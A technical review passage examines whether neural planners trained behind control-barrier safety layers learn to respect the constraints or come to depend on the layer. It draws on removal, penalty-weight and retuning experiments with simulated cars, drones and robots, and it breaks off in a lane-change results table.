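A planner that drives safely without the layer may have learned the constraint for only one gain. Suppose the control is again speed, and the planner proposes exactly the cap, 0.5(d − 5), at every gap d. It needs no layer while the gain is 0.5. If the designer lowers the gain to 0.25 for winter, the cap at a gap of 25 m falls from 10 m/s to 5 m/s, but the planner still proposes 10 m/s.

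The measure here is how much the planner's proposed speed changes with the gain, at states where the cap matters. At a gap of 25 m, a planner that follows the cap changes its proposed speed by 20 m/s per unit of gain, so halving the gain from 0.5 should lower it by 5 m/s. The test has to use the proposed speed rather than the executed speed, because the layer will also slow the car to 5 m/s after the change if the planner always proposes 30 m/s.

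A planner can adjust to changes in the gain without further training only if it receives the gain as an input or can infer it from an observation. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the safety constraint loosens as the system learns about its environment, and the agent receives the current bounds along with the state. Otherwise, the planner has to adapt through more training. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, updates to a learned shield lowered the reward in several simulated environments, and the reward recovered as the policy adjusted.

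### Why the loss may not favour compliance

The main argument for expecting reliance has two premises:

1. The training loss depends on the proposal only through the executed control.
2. The layer maps many proposals to the same executed control.

If both hold, the loss can be the same for a planner that always complies and for one that always proposes a violation. Write Φ(x, p) for the control that the layer returns at state x for a proposal p. Suppose two planners, π₁ and π₂, satisfy:

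Φ(x, π₁(x)) = Φ(x, π₂(x)) at every state x

If the safety layer turns two planners' proposals into the same controls at every step, cars that start from the same state pass through the same states, so any loss or reward computed from the drive is also the same. For example, one planner might always propose the layer's speed cap and the other always 30 m/s. At a gap of 23 m and a gain of 0.5, the first proposes 9 m/s, and the layer cuts the second's proposal to 9 m/s. Both cars drive at the cap for the whole approach, so their driving records are identical.

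The first premise fails when the designer supervises or penalises the proposals themselves. BarrierNet's driving version supervised the planner's speed and steering angle before the layer acted. Yang and colleagues add a reward term with two parts:

min(aᵀp − b, 0) + exp(−‖p − u‖²/σ²) − 1

The constraint is aᵀp ≥ b, and σ sets how quickly the second part levels off. For the planner that proposes 9 m/s, both parts are zero. For the planner that proposes 30 m/s, the first part is −21 and the second is close to −1. The second part barely changes for such large corrections, so the pull towards compliance comes from the first part.

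Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract the squared correction, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the reward. The planner that proposes 30 is corrected by 21, so its penalty is 441 times the weight. If a planner complies after being trained with a penalty like this, its compliance isn't evidence that training through the layer alone would have been enough. The same is true of BarrierNet's direct supervision.

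The second premise holds for any nearest-point layer but not for a gauge map, and it matters only where the best executed control is on the boundary of the allowed set. If the cap is 9 m/s and the expert drives at 8 m/s, only a proposal of 8 m/s gives zero loss, so the planner that proposes 30 m/s has a higher loss than a compliant one that proposes 8 m/s.

Because of action aliasing, training may still miss the compliant proposal. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a single state of a simulated quadrotor. The best action was inside the allowed set, but training did not reach it in fifty updates, whether the filter was part of the environment or a differentiable layer.

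The argument also does not rule out generalisation. Most states on an ordinary drive need no correction, so the planner receives the full gradient there. A smooth network might extend what it learns in those states to the ones where the layer intervenes, though whether it then complies with the constraint depends on what it learned.

When a planner extrapolates smoothly beyond its training data, whether it stays within the speed cap depends on how it was trained. Suppose the cap is 0.5(d − 5) m/s at a gap of d metres, and the planner copies a cautious expert who drives at 0.4(d − 5) m/s, with training examples at gaps from 15 to 35 m. The layer never intervenes, and a network that extends the expert's line to a gap of 10 m proposes 2 m/s, which is below the cap of 2.5 m/s. If instead the reward favours 15 m/s whenever the layer permits it, the layer leaves that speed unchanged only at gaps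 of 35 m or more, so the planner learns to propose a constant 15 m/s there. Extending that constant to a gap of 10 m gives a proposal six times the cap.

Cao and Borrelli's racing network shows how poorly targeted this kind of generalisation can be. The filter corrected only 6 to 7.5% of the states in the safety steps, but because all states share the network's weights, 88 to 95% of the squared change in its outputs fell on states that needed no correction. This effect on other states does not show that the network learned where the boundary lies.

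The two premises therefore show that the loss doesn't determine the proposal where the best control is on the boundary, but not that the planner will learn to make an unsafe one. That depends on its starting weights, its architecture and the states it visits, and only an experiment can show whether it happens.

### The case that reliance is no defect

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge that a planner may come to depend on its filter, and call this "not a problem" if the filter stays in use. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) supports this view with a theorem. The planner in that paper receives no information about the filter, but the filter runs throughout training and stays on afterwards.

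The theorem starts from the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A control is safe if every possible next state remains in that set. A perfect filter leaves every safe proposal unchanged and replaces each unsafe one with a safe control, which need not be the nearest.

With a perfect filter, the car never leaves the safe set during training, whatever the planner proposes. A reinforcement learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered one, provided its usual conditions still hold. If the planner's return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible, the planner and filter together come within ε of the best policy that never fails.

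The proof of this last part depends on one equality:

max over all proposals p of Q(x, φ(x, p)) = max over safe controls u of Q(x, u)

Here φ is the filter, and Q(x, u) is the reward for executing u at state x plus the discounted value of what follows. The two sides are equal because the filter outputs only safe controls and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so the planner can still execute any safe control.

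The most important assumption is that the filter permits every safe control, which a typical barrier layer does not. With 6 m/s² of braking, a car 25 m from a stopped car can travel at up to 15.5 m/s and still stop at the 5 m margin, but a barrier gain of 0.5 limits it to 10 m/s. The equality also holds for this smaller set of allowed controls, but then the planner matches only the best policy that obeys the stricter rule. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out needlessly slow driving when the gain is too low.

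The theorem also requires a fixed filter, bounded rewards, fixed dynamics and episodes that start in the safe set. A layer whose gains change during joint training violates the first condition. The result might still hold once the gains settle, but the theorem doesn't cover the period before that.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheel-drive robot car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or crossing a wall, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside a walled square. One of the two filters simulated each proposed control followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and accepted the proposal if the car could stop safely. The other judged each proposal using a learned estimate of safety. Both replaced a rejected proposal with the fallback's control.

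Over five training runs per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The filter using a learned estimate allowed some, but fewer than either of two baselines trained without a filter. The filtered planners matched or exceeded the baselines' returns, and on the circling task the planner trained with the simulating filter learned faster and earned a clearly higher return. These results fit the theorem but don't test it directly, because neither filter was provably perfect. They are better evidence that a good approximation can work.

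Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since extended the theorem to competition in *Turning Safety into Competence*. They prove that if two robots play a game behind perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies. They tested their method on four-legged robots that race to each other's touchdown line, and it won more simulated games than eight alternatives. The learned filter was not perfect, and 10% of the method's games in the symmetric version included a safety violation. They leave guarantees for imperfect filters as an open question. *FAITH* (2026), which also trains a task policy behind a learned filter, rules out a guarantee for the deployed controller because its filter only approximates the ideal one.

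The theorem applies only to the planner and filter together. As in the comparison by Markgraf and colleagues, a planner that makes unsafe proposals can still be optimal if the filter corrects them, so the theorem doesn't show how the planner would drive without the filter.

For one of the unfiltered baselines, each violation ended the training episode. Its violations became rarer as training went on, so it was learning to avoid them from its own failures. A planner behind a perfect filter can't learn this way because the filter prevents those failures.

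### Two planners, both driving at 9 m/s

With either the planner that proposes the cap or the one that always proposes 30 m/s, the car is travelling at 9 m/s when it is 23 m from the stopped car. As long as the layer works and the designer leaves it unchanged, there is no reason to prefer either planner.

If the solver then fails for half a second and the car executes the raw proposal, the compliant planner's car covers about 4 m of the 18 m to the safety margin, and the other car covers 15 m. A fallback that brakes whenever the solver fails would remove most of this difference, so someone who accepts a planner that relies on the safety layer has to put the effort into the fallback instead.

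An error in the estimated gap is a harder case, because compliance protects the car only from errors that the planner and the layer don't share. If the layer overestimates the gap by 4 m, the cap rises to 11 m/s, and the planner that proposes 30 m/s drives at 11. The compliant planner stays at 9 if it judges the gap correctly from its own observations, but if it uses the same wrong estimate as the layer, it proposes 11 too.

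Relying on the layer can also be the better option. If the designer raises the gain to 0.75, the cap becomes 13.5 m/s. The planner that proposes 30 m/s immediately speeds up to the new cap, while a planner that has learned the old cap stays at 9 m/s until it is retrained. A designer who expects to retune the layer often might prefer a planner that leaves the constraint entirely to the layer.

An engineer can distinguish the two planners from a log of their proposals, without switching the layer off. The layer leaves one planner's proposals unchanged and corrects the other's by 21 m/s.

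## What happens when the layer is removed

Researchers have trained simulated navigation robots, drones, spacecraft and racing cars with a safety layer or filter and then tested them without it. In two of the experiments, the layer was differentiable and gradients passed through it during training. Yun and colleagues trained a quadrotor this way with reinforcement learning, and Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues trained a drone by imitation (*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, 2026). In the other experiments, no gradient passed through the correction. Yang and colleagues, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, and Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, 2022) made the filter part of the environment, while Cao and Borrelli used theirs only to compute training targets.

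### Training with a filter, a penalty or both

CBF-RL separates the effect of the filter that corrects proposals during training from the effect of the penalty on unsafe proposals. Other studies tend to change both together. In Yang and colleagues' navigation task, a point robot had to reach a goal in a two-dimensional world without hitting a wall or any of several randomly placed obstacles. The planner proposed a velocity, and the filter corrected it with a closed-form barrier projection. The researchers trained one planner for each combination of filter and penalty, using 4,096 simulated worlds in parallel, and tested the planners in 1,000 random worlds.

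| Training | Success with the filter on | Success without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, a planner trained behind it with no penalty performed worse than one trained without a filter. The 12.7-point gap is nearly six times the sampling error of 1,000 test runs, but the results include no measure of variation across repeated training runs. The likely cause is that the filter prevented the collisions that the other planner learned from.

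Nearly all the internalising came from the penalty, which raised unaided success by 40 percentage points for planners trained without the filter and by 54 for those trained with it. Adding the filter to the penalty gained only 0.8 points, or eight worlds in 1,000, which could be chance. The filter helped more when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion, with unaided success at 91.7% for the combination and 87.6% for the penalty alone. The filter also prevented violations during training, which matters if training happens on a real machine.

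The penalty for violating the barrier condition was strong. A proposal that violated it by only 0.2 lost at least 20 points, as much as the planner earned per step by moving towards the goal at full speed. A collision itself lost one point. The 51.4% baseline may therefore be low partly because the collision penalty was small, and the planner might have learned less from a weaker penalty on violations.

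*Guided by Guardrails* (2025) found that relying on a barrier-based reward without the filter's interventions hindered learning. It instead phases the filter out during training, so that the agent gradually encounters dangerous states. The agent first learned to reach the goal and then to avoid obstacles, and by the end the filter hardly ever intervened. A falling intervention rate is weaker evidence than a run without the filter, because a filter that is being phased out has less opportunity to intervene.

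Yang and colleagues' filter was outside the network, but this may not matter because they trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples its proposals and has a critic that scores only states. Markgraf and colleagues proved that a filter and a differentiable layer produce identical planners under a closely related algorithm of this kind. A planner trained with PPO through a differentiable layer, with no penalty, would therefore probably do about as badly without the layer as the filter-only planner does without its filter. The argument doesn't extend to imitation learning, where the planner copies an expert's controls.

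Yang and colleagues also trained walking controllers for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, with both the filter and the penalty, and ran them on the real robot without the filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed into them. It also climbed stairs with 0.3 m risers, on which a controller trained without the barrier terms caught its feet and stumbled. These demonstrations show that safe behaviour can carry over to hardware without the filter. They don't include success rates or controllers trained with only the filter or only the penalty, so they don't show whether the behaviour came from one of these or from the combination.

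### How the penalty weight affects dependence

In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' main experiment, whether the planner could fly without its filter depended on how heavily training penalized the filter's corrections. A simulated Crazyflie quadrotor had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. It earned at most 1 per step, and less the farther it was from the path, for a maximum return of 250. During training, a predictive filter corrected each action the planner proposed, and the reward subtracted a weight times the squared correction as a penalty. The researchers trained five planners per weight and tested each from 100 starting states. The returns below exclude the penalty.

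| Training | Return with the filter on | Return without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |

A drone that stayed about 1.25 m from its reference point throughout the flight would earn a return of 11.2. At the two lower weights, then, the planners had learned to cut across the limits and had also lost the ability to follow the path without the filter, although they followed it well with the filter on.

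This is not visible in the return measured with the filter on. A designer who chose the weight by that return would choose 1, which scored 3.4 points higher than 10, with a standard deviation of 14 for each. Without the filter, a weight of 1 scored about 180 points lower than a weight of 10. Even at a weight of 10, the return without the filter had a standard deviation of 50, so some flights went much worse than the average.

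A planner that recovers its return can still be unsafe. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter, every planner violated constraints, though those trained with heavier penalties did so less often. The position limits were 5% tighter than the extent of the figure-eight, so following the path exactly would break them. They conclude that the filter should stay on, even for planners trained with a penalty. They also flew a real Crazyflie, but the removal results come from simulation.

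Hamilton and colleagues studied dependence on a larger scale, training 880 planners to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The docking filter enforced a speed limit that became stricter near the target. The researchers trained ten planners per configuration and tested each 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off. The table covers planners trained with PPO behind one type of filter. This filter hands control to a backup controller whenever the planner's proposed action would leave the backup unable to keep the system safe.

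| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with the filter on | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | no | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | no | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | yes | 89% | 92% |

The pendulum planners did not depend on the filter, probably because the reward is highest when the pendulum is upright, well inside its limits. In docking, the reward for approaching the target favours speed, which conflicts with the constraint. In two-dimensional docking, the penalty raised success without the filter by 12 points but lowered success with it by 19. The penalty was only 0.001 per step, but it could add up to 1 over a full episode, as much as the reward for docking.

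Hamilton and colleagues found that planners sometimes become dependent on the safety layer. Whether they did varied with the random seed as well as the configuration, which is a reason to distrust a removal test on a single trained network. Dependence was more common with PPO than with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also learns from data gathered by earlier versions of the planner.

Planners trained with filters that switch to a backup at the last moment performed better without the filter than planners trained with filters that make the smallest correction with a quadratic program (QP). Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since a late switch lets the planner try more of its own controls, whereas a minimal correction keeps steering it away from the boundary. A BarrierNet layer also makes minimal corrections with a QP.

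Across all their experiments, the planners that performed best without a filter had usually trained without one, with a penalty for actual violations. This fits CBF-RL's 91.9% for training with the penalty alone. The method is little help for training on a real car, because the planner has to commit violations to learn from them.

### Alternating imitation and safety steps

Cao and Borrelli intended from the start to remove the filter, so their method uses it only to compute where a proposal should have been. They tested the method with a simulated racing car on an L-shaped track, counting an episode as a violation if the car strayed more than 0.55 m from the centreline or turned more than 90 degrees from the track's direction. The method cut violations from 15% of episodes under plain imitation to 1%, without increasing lap times.

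Each training cycle consists of one ordinary imitation step and a block of safety steps. For each state in the block, the filter computes the nearest allowed control u to the current proposal p, and the network takes a gradient step on:

½‖p − u‖²

Training uses the correction itself as the gradient, so the filter doesn't have to be differentiated or be a quadratic program. Cao and Borrelli's filter tests 57 candidate controls near the proposed one. It accepts a candidate if the car could apply it and then brake back to the centreline without leaving a slightly narrowed version of the track. It then returns the accepted candidate closest to the proposal.

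In the stopped-car example, alternating between imitation and safety steps gives a different result from adding the two losses. Suppose the expert drives at 12 m/s, the cap is 10 m/s, and each step moves the proposal a fifth of the way to its target. With one imitation step and eight safety steps per cycle, the proposal settles to about 10.08 m/s at the end of each cycle. With a summed loss and equal weights, it settles at 11 m/s, and the safety penalty would have to be weighted about 25 times as heavily as the imitation loss to reach 10.08 m/s. In racing, the number of safety steps grows logarithmically from one to eight over 300 rounds of training.

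| Training method | Safety updates per imitation step | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | none | 15.3% |
| Summed loss | 1 | 20.7% |
| Summed loss, same number of updates as alternating | 1 to 8 | 5.7% |
| Alternating | 1 | 11.7% |
| Alternating, corrections computed once per block | 1 to 8 | 6.1% |
| Alternating, corrections recomputed at every step | 1 to 8 | 1.0% |
| Alternating, corrections recomputed at every step | 7 | 2.5% |

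All the methods with a safety loss in this table use a safety weight of 10. Most of the gain comes from taking many safety steps and recomputing the correction before each one. The advantage also depends on the weight, which scales the safety step in the alternating method. At a weight of 0.1, the alternating method had violations in 13.9% of episodes, while the summed loss had its best result, 5.8%. At weights of 10 and 100, the alternating method's rate was near 1%, so the weight has to be large but doesn't need precise tuning.

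### Why the proof does not cover the racing car

In the theory, recomputing the correction matters because the network uses one set of weights for all training states and may be unable to output the exact corrected control at each one. If the corrected controls are kept as fixed targets, training can stall outside the allowed set. With recomputed targets, each step only has to move the proposals closer to the allowed set.

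The proof must assume that a safety step moves the proposals mostly in the right direction. The error κ_S is the ratio of unwanted to wanted movement. If κ_S is below 1 and the other conditions hold, enough safety steps bring the training proposals as close to the allowed set as desired. Bounding their final distance from the best safe imitation also requires the sum of κ_S and a similar error for the imitation step to be below 1.

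In racing, κ_S was at least about 0.94, because most of each safety block's effect fell on states that needed no correction. The theorem therefore guarantees a reduction of at most 6% in the remaining violation after one safety step, and at most 39% after eight. The second condition fails altogether. The proof also assumes a fixed data set and convex allowed sets with exact projections, but the racing data grew during training and the filter only approximated a projection onto a nonconvex set.

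In a simpler problem, the results depended on the share of states that needed correction. Cao and Borrelli trained a network to plan 20 moves for a mass on a line, with limits on its position, speed and acceleration. About 70% of the unconstrained plans broke the limits, and alternating reduced violations from 58% of episodes to 1% or less. When the network instead output one control at a time and imitated a simple controller, only 1.5% of states needed correction, and more safety steps no longer brought the network closer to the best safe solution. Ordinary driving resembles the second case because most moments need no correction.

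The racing car improved because of the data its network collected while driving during training. In Cao and Borrelli's retraining test, planners trained by plain imitation on data from a run with safety steps had violations in 13 of 360 episodes, close to the original planners' 9 of 360. Planners trained the same way on data from a plain imitation run had violations in 110 of 360.

Comparing 13 with 110 overstates the effect, because retraining added variation. The planners that had collected the plain imitation data had violations in 55 of 360 episodes, half as many as the networks retrained on that data. Even compared with 55, the data from the safer run gave a fourfold improvement. Cao and Borrelli did not retrain on data from the summed-loss runs, so it is unclear whether that data was worse or the summed loss itself limited the planners' performance.

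The gain came from changes in the training data, so a planner trained on a fixed set of recorded drives cannot improve this way, whatever loss it uses.

### Switching off a differentiable layer

Yun and colleagues' quadrotor experiment best isolates the effect of joint training, because the planner was not penalized when the layer corrected it and its proposals were not supervised. The layer had kept every episode safe, but without it the drone exceeded its 3 m ceiling in all 1,000 test episodes, by an average of 0.49 m at its highest point. Yun and colleagues conclude that the network "has not simply internalized the hard safety constraint".

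With the layer off, the drone was free to follow the loop through the ceiling, yet its average position error rose from 0.50 m to 0.84 m and its velocity error more than tripled. The planner had therefore learned proposals that produced good flight only after correction, rather than proposals for the full loop that the layer then cut short. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' planners with light penalties failed in the same way, although no gradient had passed through their filter.

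Two features of the design made reliance on the layer likely. Yun and colleagues started the planner from a network that already flew the loop without regard to the ceiling, and the best executed path ran close to the ceiling, where compliant and unsafe proposals earn the same reward. They also tested removal on only one planner, chosen because it had the best tracking of ten, and it may press harder against the ceiling than the others. They do not report how far above the ceiling the starting network flew without a layer, so training may have reduced the overshoot without eliminating it.

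Findeisen and colleagues come closer to BarrierNet. Their drone flies through simulated indoor mazes, using 32 laser range readings, its velocity and the next waypoint to propose an acceleration. An expert with access to the map supplied about 83,000 example controls. The safety layer confines the acceleration to an ellipse that keeps the drone inside a mapped section of corridor. Ten network blocks approximate the projection onto this ellipse, and every block returns an allowed control, so stopping early costs accuracy but not safety. The training loss is:

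‖u − u_expert‖² + 0.1‖p − u_expert‖²

Here u is the executed control and p is the proposal. Like BarrierNet's direct supervision, the second term gives the proposal a gradient that doesn't pass through the layer. Findeisen and colleagues added this term because the gradient through the layer can vanish.

The experiment compared the jointly trained planner with its layer on, the same planner with its layer bypassed, and a planner trained by plain imitation with no layer. Each figure covers 108 flights, one for each combination of six unseen mazes, six starting states and three training seeds. Flights that neither arrived nor hit a wall ran out of time.

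| Training examples | Joint training, layer on | Joint training, layer bypassed | Trained and flown without a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 arrivals, 0 hits | 78 arrivals, 6 hits | 90 arrivals, 0 hits |
| 20,000 | 90 arrivals, 0 hits | 54 arrivals, 0 hits | 90 arrivals, 0 hits |
| About 83,000 | 96 arrivals, 0 hits | 72 arrivals, 0 hits | 102 arrivals, 0 hits |

Bypassing the layer cut arrivals from 89% to 63% of flights across the three data sets, while the planner that never had a layer arrived in 87%. Joint training therefore made the planner worse at the task when the layer was bypassed. It had much less effect on wall contacts, which occurred in six of 324 bypassed flights, all at one bend and with one training seed. The planner that never had a layer also hit walls, in 18 of 1,296 flights on 72 further mazes when trained on 10,000 examples.

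The loss may explain the lost arrivals. When the layer leaves a proposal unchanged, both terms pull it towards the expert, with a total weight of 1.1. When a flat constraint is active, the first term has no gradient perpendicular to the boundary, so only the weight of 0.1 remains and the pull in that direction is one eleventh as strong. This ratio is only a rough guide because the ellipse is curved and the projection is approximate. Still, training puts little weight on errors in the direction that the layer corrects, and those errors matter once the layer is removed.

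These errors were small. Even with the full data set, the layer corrected about two fifths of the proposals, but the typical unsafe proposal lay only 2% beyond the edge of the ellipse, measured from its centre. The planner had nearly internalised the constraint if judged by the size of the corrections, but not by how often it needed them. Neither measure was enough to predict that removing the layer would reduce arrivals by a quarter. Small errors can accumulate over a flight because each one changes the state from which the planner makes its next proposal.

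Findeisen and colleagues also made the test harder by holding the first proposed acceleration for ten further control intervals, or one second. Without a layer, both planners then hit walls in more than half of their flights. With the layer on, the jointly trained planner hit none, because the layer corrected the outdated proposal using the drone's current state. Low contact rates in the ordinary test are therefore weak evidence of how a planner without the layer will behave when part of the system is delayed.

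### What carries over to a road-driving planner

No published study appears to have removed the layer from a jointly trained road-driving planner and measured the effect. BarrierNet's 2022 crash rate of 0.53 "without the safety layer" may be such a result, but it is unclear whether that network had been trained with a layer. *A Differentiable Chassis Safety Layer for Intelligent Vehicle Motion Control* compares several versions of its controller in high-speed lane changes, but none is clearly the jointly trained planner with its layer removed.

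The closest work on road traffic does not backpropagate through its safety filter. When Xu and colleagues adapt a planner to a new map, they penalize it in proportion to how much the filter changes the car's next speed and steering angle. They do this because the filter flattens the gradient wherever it maps many proposals to one control, and because someone may later deploy the planner without the filter. The CBF-RL and quadrotor results support adding such a penalty, and suggest testing several penalty weights with the filter off before choosing one.

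A BarrierNet-style planner resembles the drone in the maze more than the quadrotor under the ceiling. Like the drone, BarrierNet's driving planner imitates an expert that satisfies the constraint, and it has a loss that bypasses the layer. Its proposals would therefore probably often be nearly safe rather than ignore obstacles. The car would probably still drive worse with the layer off, perhaps worse than with a network that never had one.

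BarrierNet's planner could rely more heavily on its safety layer than the maze drone's did. The gains that set the layer's strictness are trainable, so training can reduce an error by changing a gain instead of the proposal. The maze drone's layer had no learned gains. BarrierNet's direct loss also supervises the proposal only through speed and steering angle. None of the removal experiments used learned gains, so how much these differences matter is unknown.

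A given error would also be more dangerous in a car than in a drone. A drone that loses its safety layer in a maze can hover until its time runs out, and most of the failed flights ended without a collision. A car travelling at 15 m/s cannot wait safely in this way, because it keeps moving towards the obstacle if it does nothing.

The missing experiment would take fairly little work. BarrierNet's layer already has the proposed acceleration and steering rate as explicit inputs, so researchers can test the same trained weights in simulation with the layer on and with the proposed controls executed directly. The comparison also needs a network of the same design trained without a layer, and several training seeds for each network, because results varied between seeds in both Hamilton and colleagues' docking tasks and the maze.

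## What happens when the layer is retuned, replaced or added late

Suppose the designer lowers the stopped car's gain from 0.5 to 0.3 for winter. At a gap of 25 m, the speed cap falls from 10 m/s to 6 m/s. A planner that proposes 9 m/s complied with the old setting, but the layer now has to correct its proposals until the planner is retrained. A planner that always proposes 30 m/s works with the new setting immediately, because it already relies on the layer to limit its speed. Retuning can therefore be harder when the planner has learned one setting than when it relies on the layer.

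That advantage depends on how the planner relies on the layer. The planner that always proposes 30 m/s adapts because its proposal is the same whatever the car's state. But Yun and colleagues' quadrotor planner produced good flight only after one particular layer had corrected its proposals, so retuning that layer could spoil the flight even if every new correction were safe.

### Lowering the gain in mid-approach

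The timing of the change matters too. Let the planner command acceleration, with both gains of the high-order barrier at 0.5. The car is at the 25 m gap, travelling at 10 m/s, and the layer requires it to brake at 5 m/s². If both gains drop to 0.3 at that moment, the required braking falls to 4.2 m/s², so the more cautious setting makes the car brake less. If the planner keeps asking for more speed, the distance to the safety margin after t seconds is:

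h(t) = (20 − 4t)e^(−0.3t)

The car reaches the margin after 5 s, still moving at 0.9 m/s, and stops 1.1 m inside it. With the old gains, it would never have crossed the margin. The new gains allow only 6 m/s at this gap, so a car already doing 10 m/s starts outside the set of states that the theorem covers.

A designer can avoid this by changing the gains between drives, or by lowering them gradually and including the derivative ṗ₁ in the constraint. The second option causes extra braking.

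A lower bound on the gain would also have ruled out the switch. Ma, Zhang and colleagues built such a bound into a network that chooses the gains (*Learning Differentiable Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions*, 2022). For the stopped car, their lower bound on the first gain is the speed divided by the distance to the margin, which is 10/20, or 0.5, so their network could not have output 0.3.

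### Gains chosen for each environment

Ma and colleagues wanted to avoid retuning by hand. In their opening example, a gain that took a simulated point smoothly past one obstacle sent it on a long detour around another. They kept the controller fixed and trained only a network that set its gains, by differentiating through the quadratic program (QP) and the whole simulated trajectory. The network's inputs were the starting state and the obstacle's position, size and orientation, and the gains stayed constant for the rest of the run.

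The loss was the summed squared distance to the goal. For a point controlled through its acceleration, the average loss was 26.7 with learned gains and 26.9 with random valid gains, so the choice of gains hardly mattered. It mattered much more with two obstacles, where the average was 40.6 with learned gains and 62.3 with random ones, although the network had trained with one obstacle at a time.

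Ma and colleagues also rescaled the gains after training, in a harder system where the control is the fourth derivative of position. Tripling the learned values raised the loss from 33.9 to 65.9, and halving them raised it to 37.9. This was one illustrative case. The controller had never trained with the layer, so the test measures how good the gains were rather than how well a planner copes with new ones. They left joint training of the controller and the layer to future work.

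*FAITH* includes a wider sweep on a simulated humanoid robot that had to keep out of marked areas. The researchers trained a walking controller without any filter, then added a simple barrier filter at four gains. In a second task, the robot was pushed at the start of each episode.

| Filter | Walking: safe episodes | Walking: return | Pushed: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 2,428 | 21.5% |
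| Gain 5 | 94.8% | 2,373 | 60.1% |
| Gain 1 | 99.7% | 2,362 | 78.6% |
| Gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.4% |
| Gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.5% |
| Learned filter, trained with the controller | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.5% |

Retuning worked smoothly here, and a gain of 1 reduced the return in the walking task by less than 3%. One reason may be that the filter edits the velocity command before it reaches the walking controller, which was trained to follow velocity commands and so can treat a corrected one like any other. In a car, the equivalent filter would sit between the planner and the low-level controller that tracks the planner's target speed. The sweep doesn't test how a planner above the filter would respond.

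Retraining for each gain doesn't make a loose gain safe. In a simpler task from the same paper, a point on a line had to stay within 1 m of the centre but earned the most reward 2 m away, which encouraged the planner to exploit a loose barrier. The barrier ignored the limit on acceleration. A planner trained through it at a gain of 0.5 was safe in 99.95% of episodes that started from recoverable states, while one trained at a gain of 3 was never safe.

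No published study appears to have trained a road-driving planner jointly with a layer and then swept the gain with the planner's weights frozen.

### A steering layer that accounts for the tyres

The most direct driving evidence on adding a safety layer late comes from ChassisOptNet, the network in *A Differentiable Chassis Safety Layer for Intelligent Vehicle Motion Control* (October 2026). It steers a simulated four-wheel-steering car along a given path. A separate controller handles the speed, so the safety layer can change the front and rear steering angles but can't brake.

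The layer enforces three kinds of constraint. The actuator limits cap the steering angles and how fast they change. The tyre constraints keep each tyre's force within the available grip:

(F_x/μF_z)² + (F_y/μF_z)² ≤ 1 − ρ

F_x and F_y are the forces along and across the tyre, F_z is the load on it, μ is the friction coefficient, and ρ is a reserve. Unlike the vehicle model in BarrierNet's driving study, this one therefore includes grip. The handling constraint limits a combination of sideslip β, the angle between where the car points and where it travels, and yaw rate r, the speed at which it turns:

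|β|/β_max + |r|/r_max ≤ 1

This gives four linear inequalities. Steering changes the rates of sideslip and yaw directly, so each inequality becomes an ordinary barrier condition with its own gain.

The planner proposes ten pairs of steering angles, covering half a second. The layer corrects the first pair with a QP, feeds the result into a model of the car, and uses the predicted state to set up the constraints for the second pair. It repeats this until it has solved a QP for each of the ten pairs. A gradient at the last step can pass back through the earlier corrections and the predicted motion between them, so training can in principle account for how an early correction affects later ones. The car executes only the first pair before the planner proposes a new set.

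The actuator limits are hard, but the tyre and handling constraints have slack variables with a penalty of 10,000 times the squared slack. A squared penalty always allows a small violation. With the same weight, the stopped car's layer would turn a proposal of 15 m/s into 10.0005 m/s instead of 10. The violation is negligible when the constraints can be met. When the actuator limits make that impossible, the violation grows and the car is no longer guaranteed to stay within the handling limits. In a sharp turn on a slippery surface, the car briefly exceeded them.

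### Two stages of training

The expert was a model predictive controller, which supplied 181 successful drives at 30 to 60 km/h. In the first stage, the planner imitated the controller's steering for 160 passes through the data, with no safety layer. The second stage lasted 340 passes and added several losses to the imitation loss.

One loss pulls the proposal towards the layer's corrected steering. It applies only when the planner's predicted motion exceeds the tyre or handling limits and is also riskier than the expert's by a set margin, so the planner can approach the limits where the expert does. Other losses penalise excess risk and poor tracking in sharp bends, both calculated from the motion that the uncorrected proposals would produce.

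The researchers then tested four versions in single and double lane changes at 80 to 90 km/h, well above the training speeds.

| Controller | Largest lateral error | Mean lateral error | Mean sideslip | Highest yaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0.456 m | 0.115 m | 1.7° | 23.6°/s |
| Planner with a fixed filter | over 3 m (failed) | – | – | – |
| Planner with the differentiable layer, no joint training | 1.874 m | 0.498 m | 3.5° | 14.1°/s |
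| Planner and layer after joint training | 0.342 m | 0.101 m | 2.4° | 25.7°/s |

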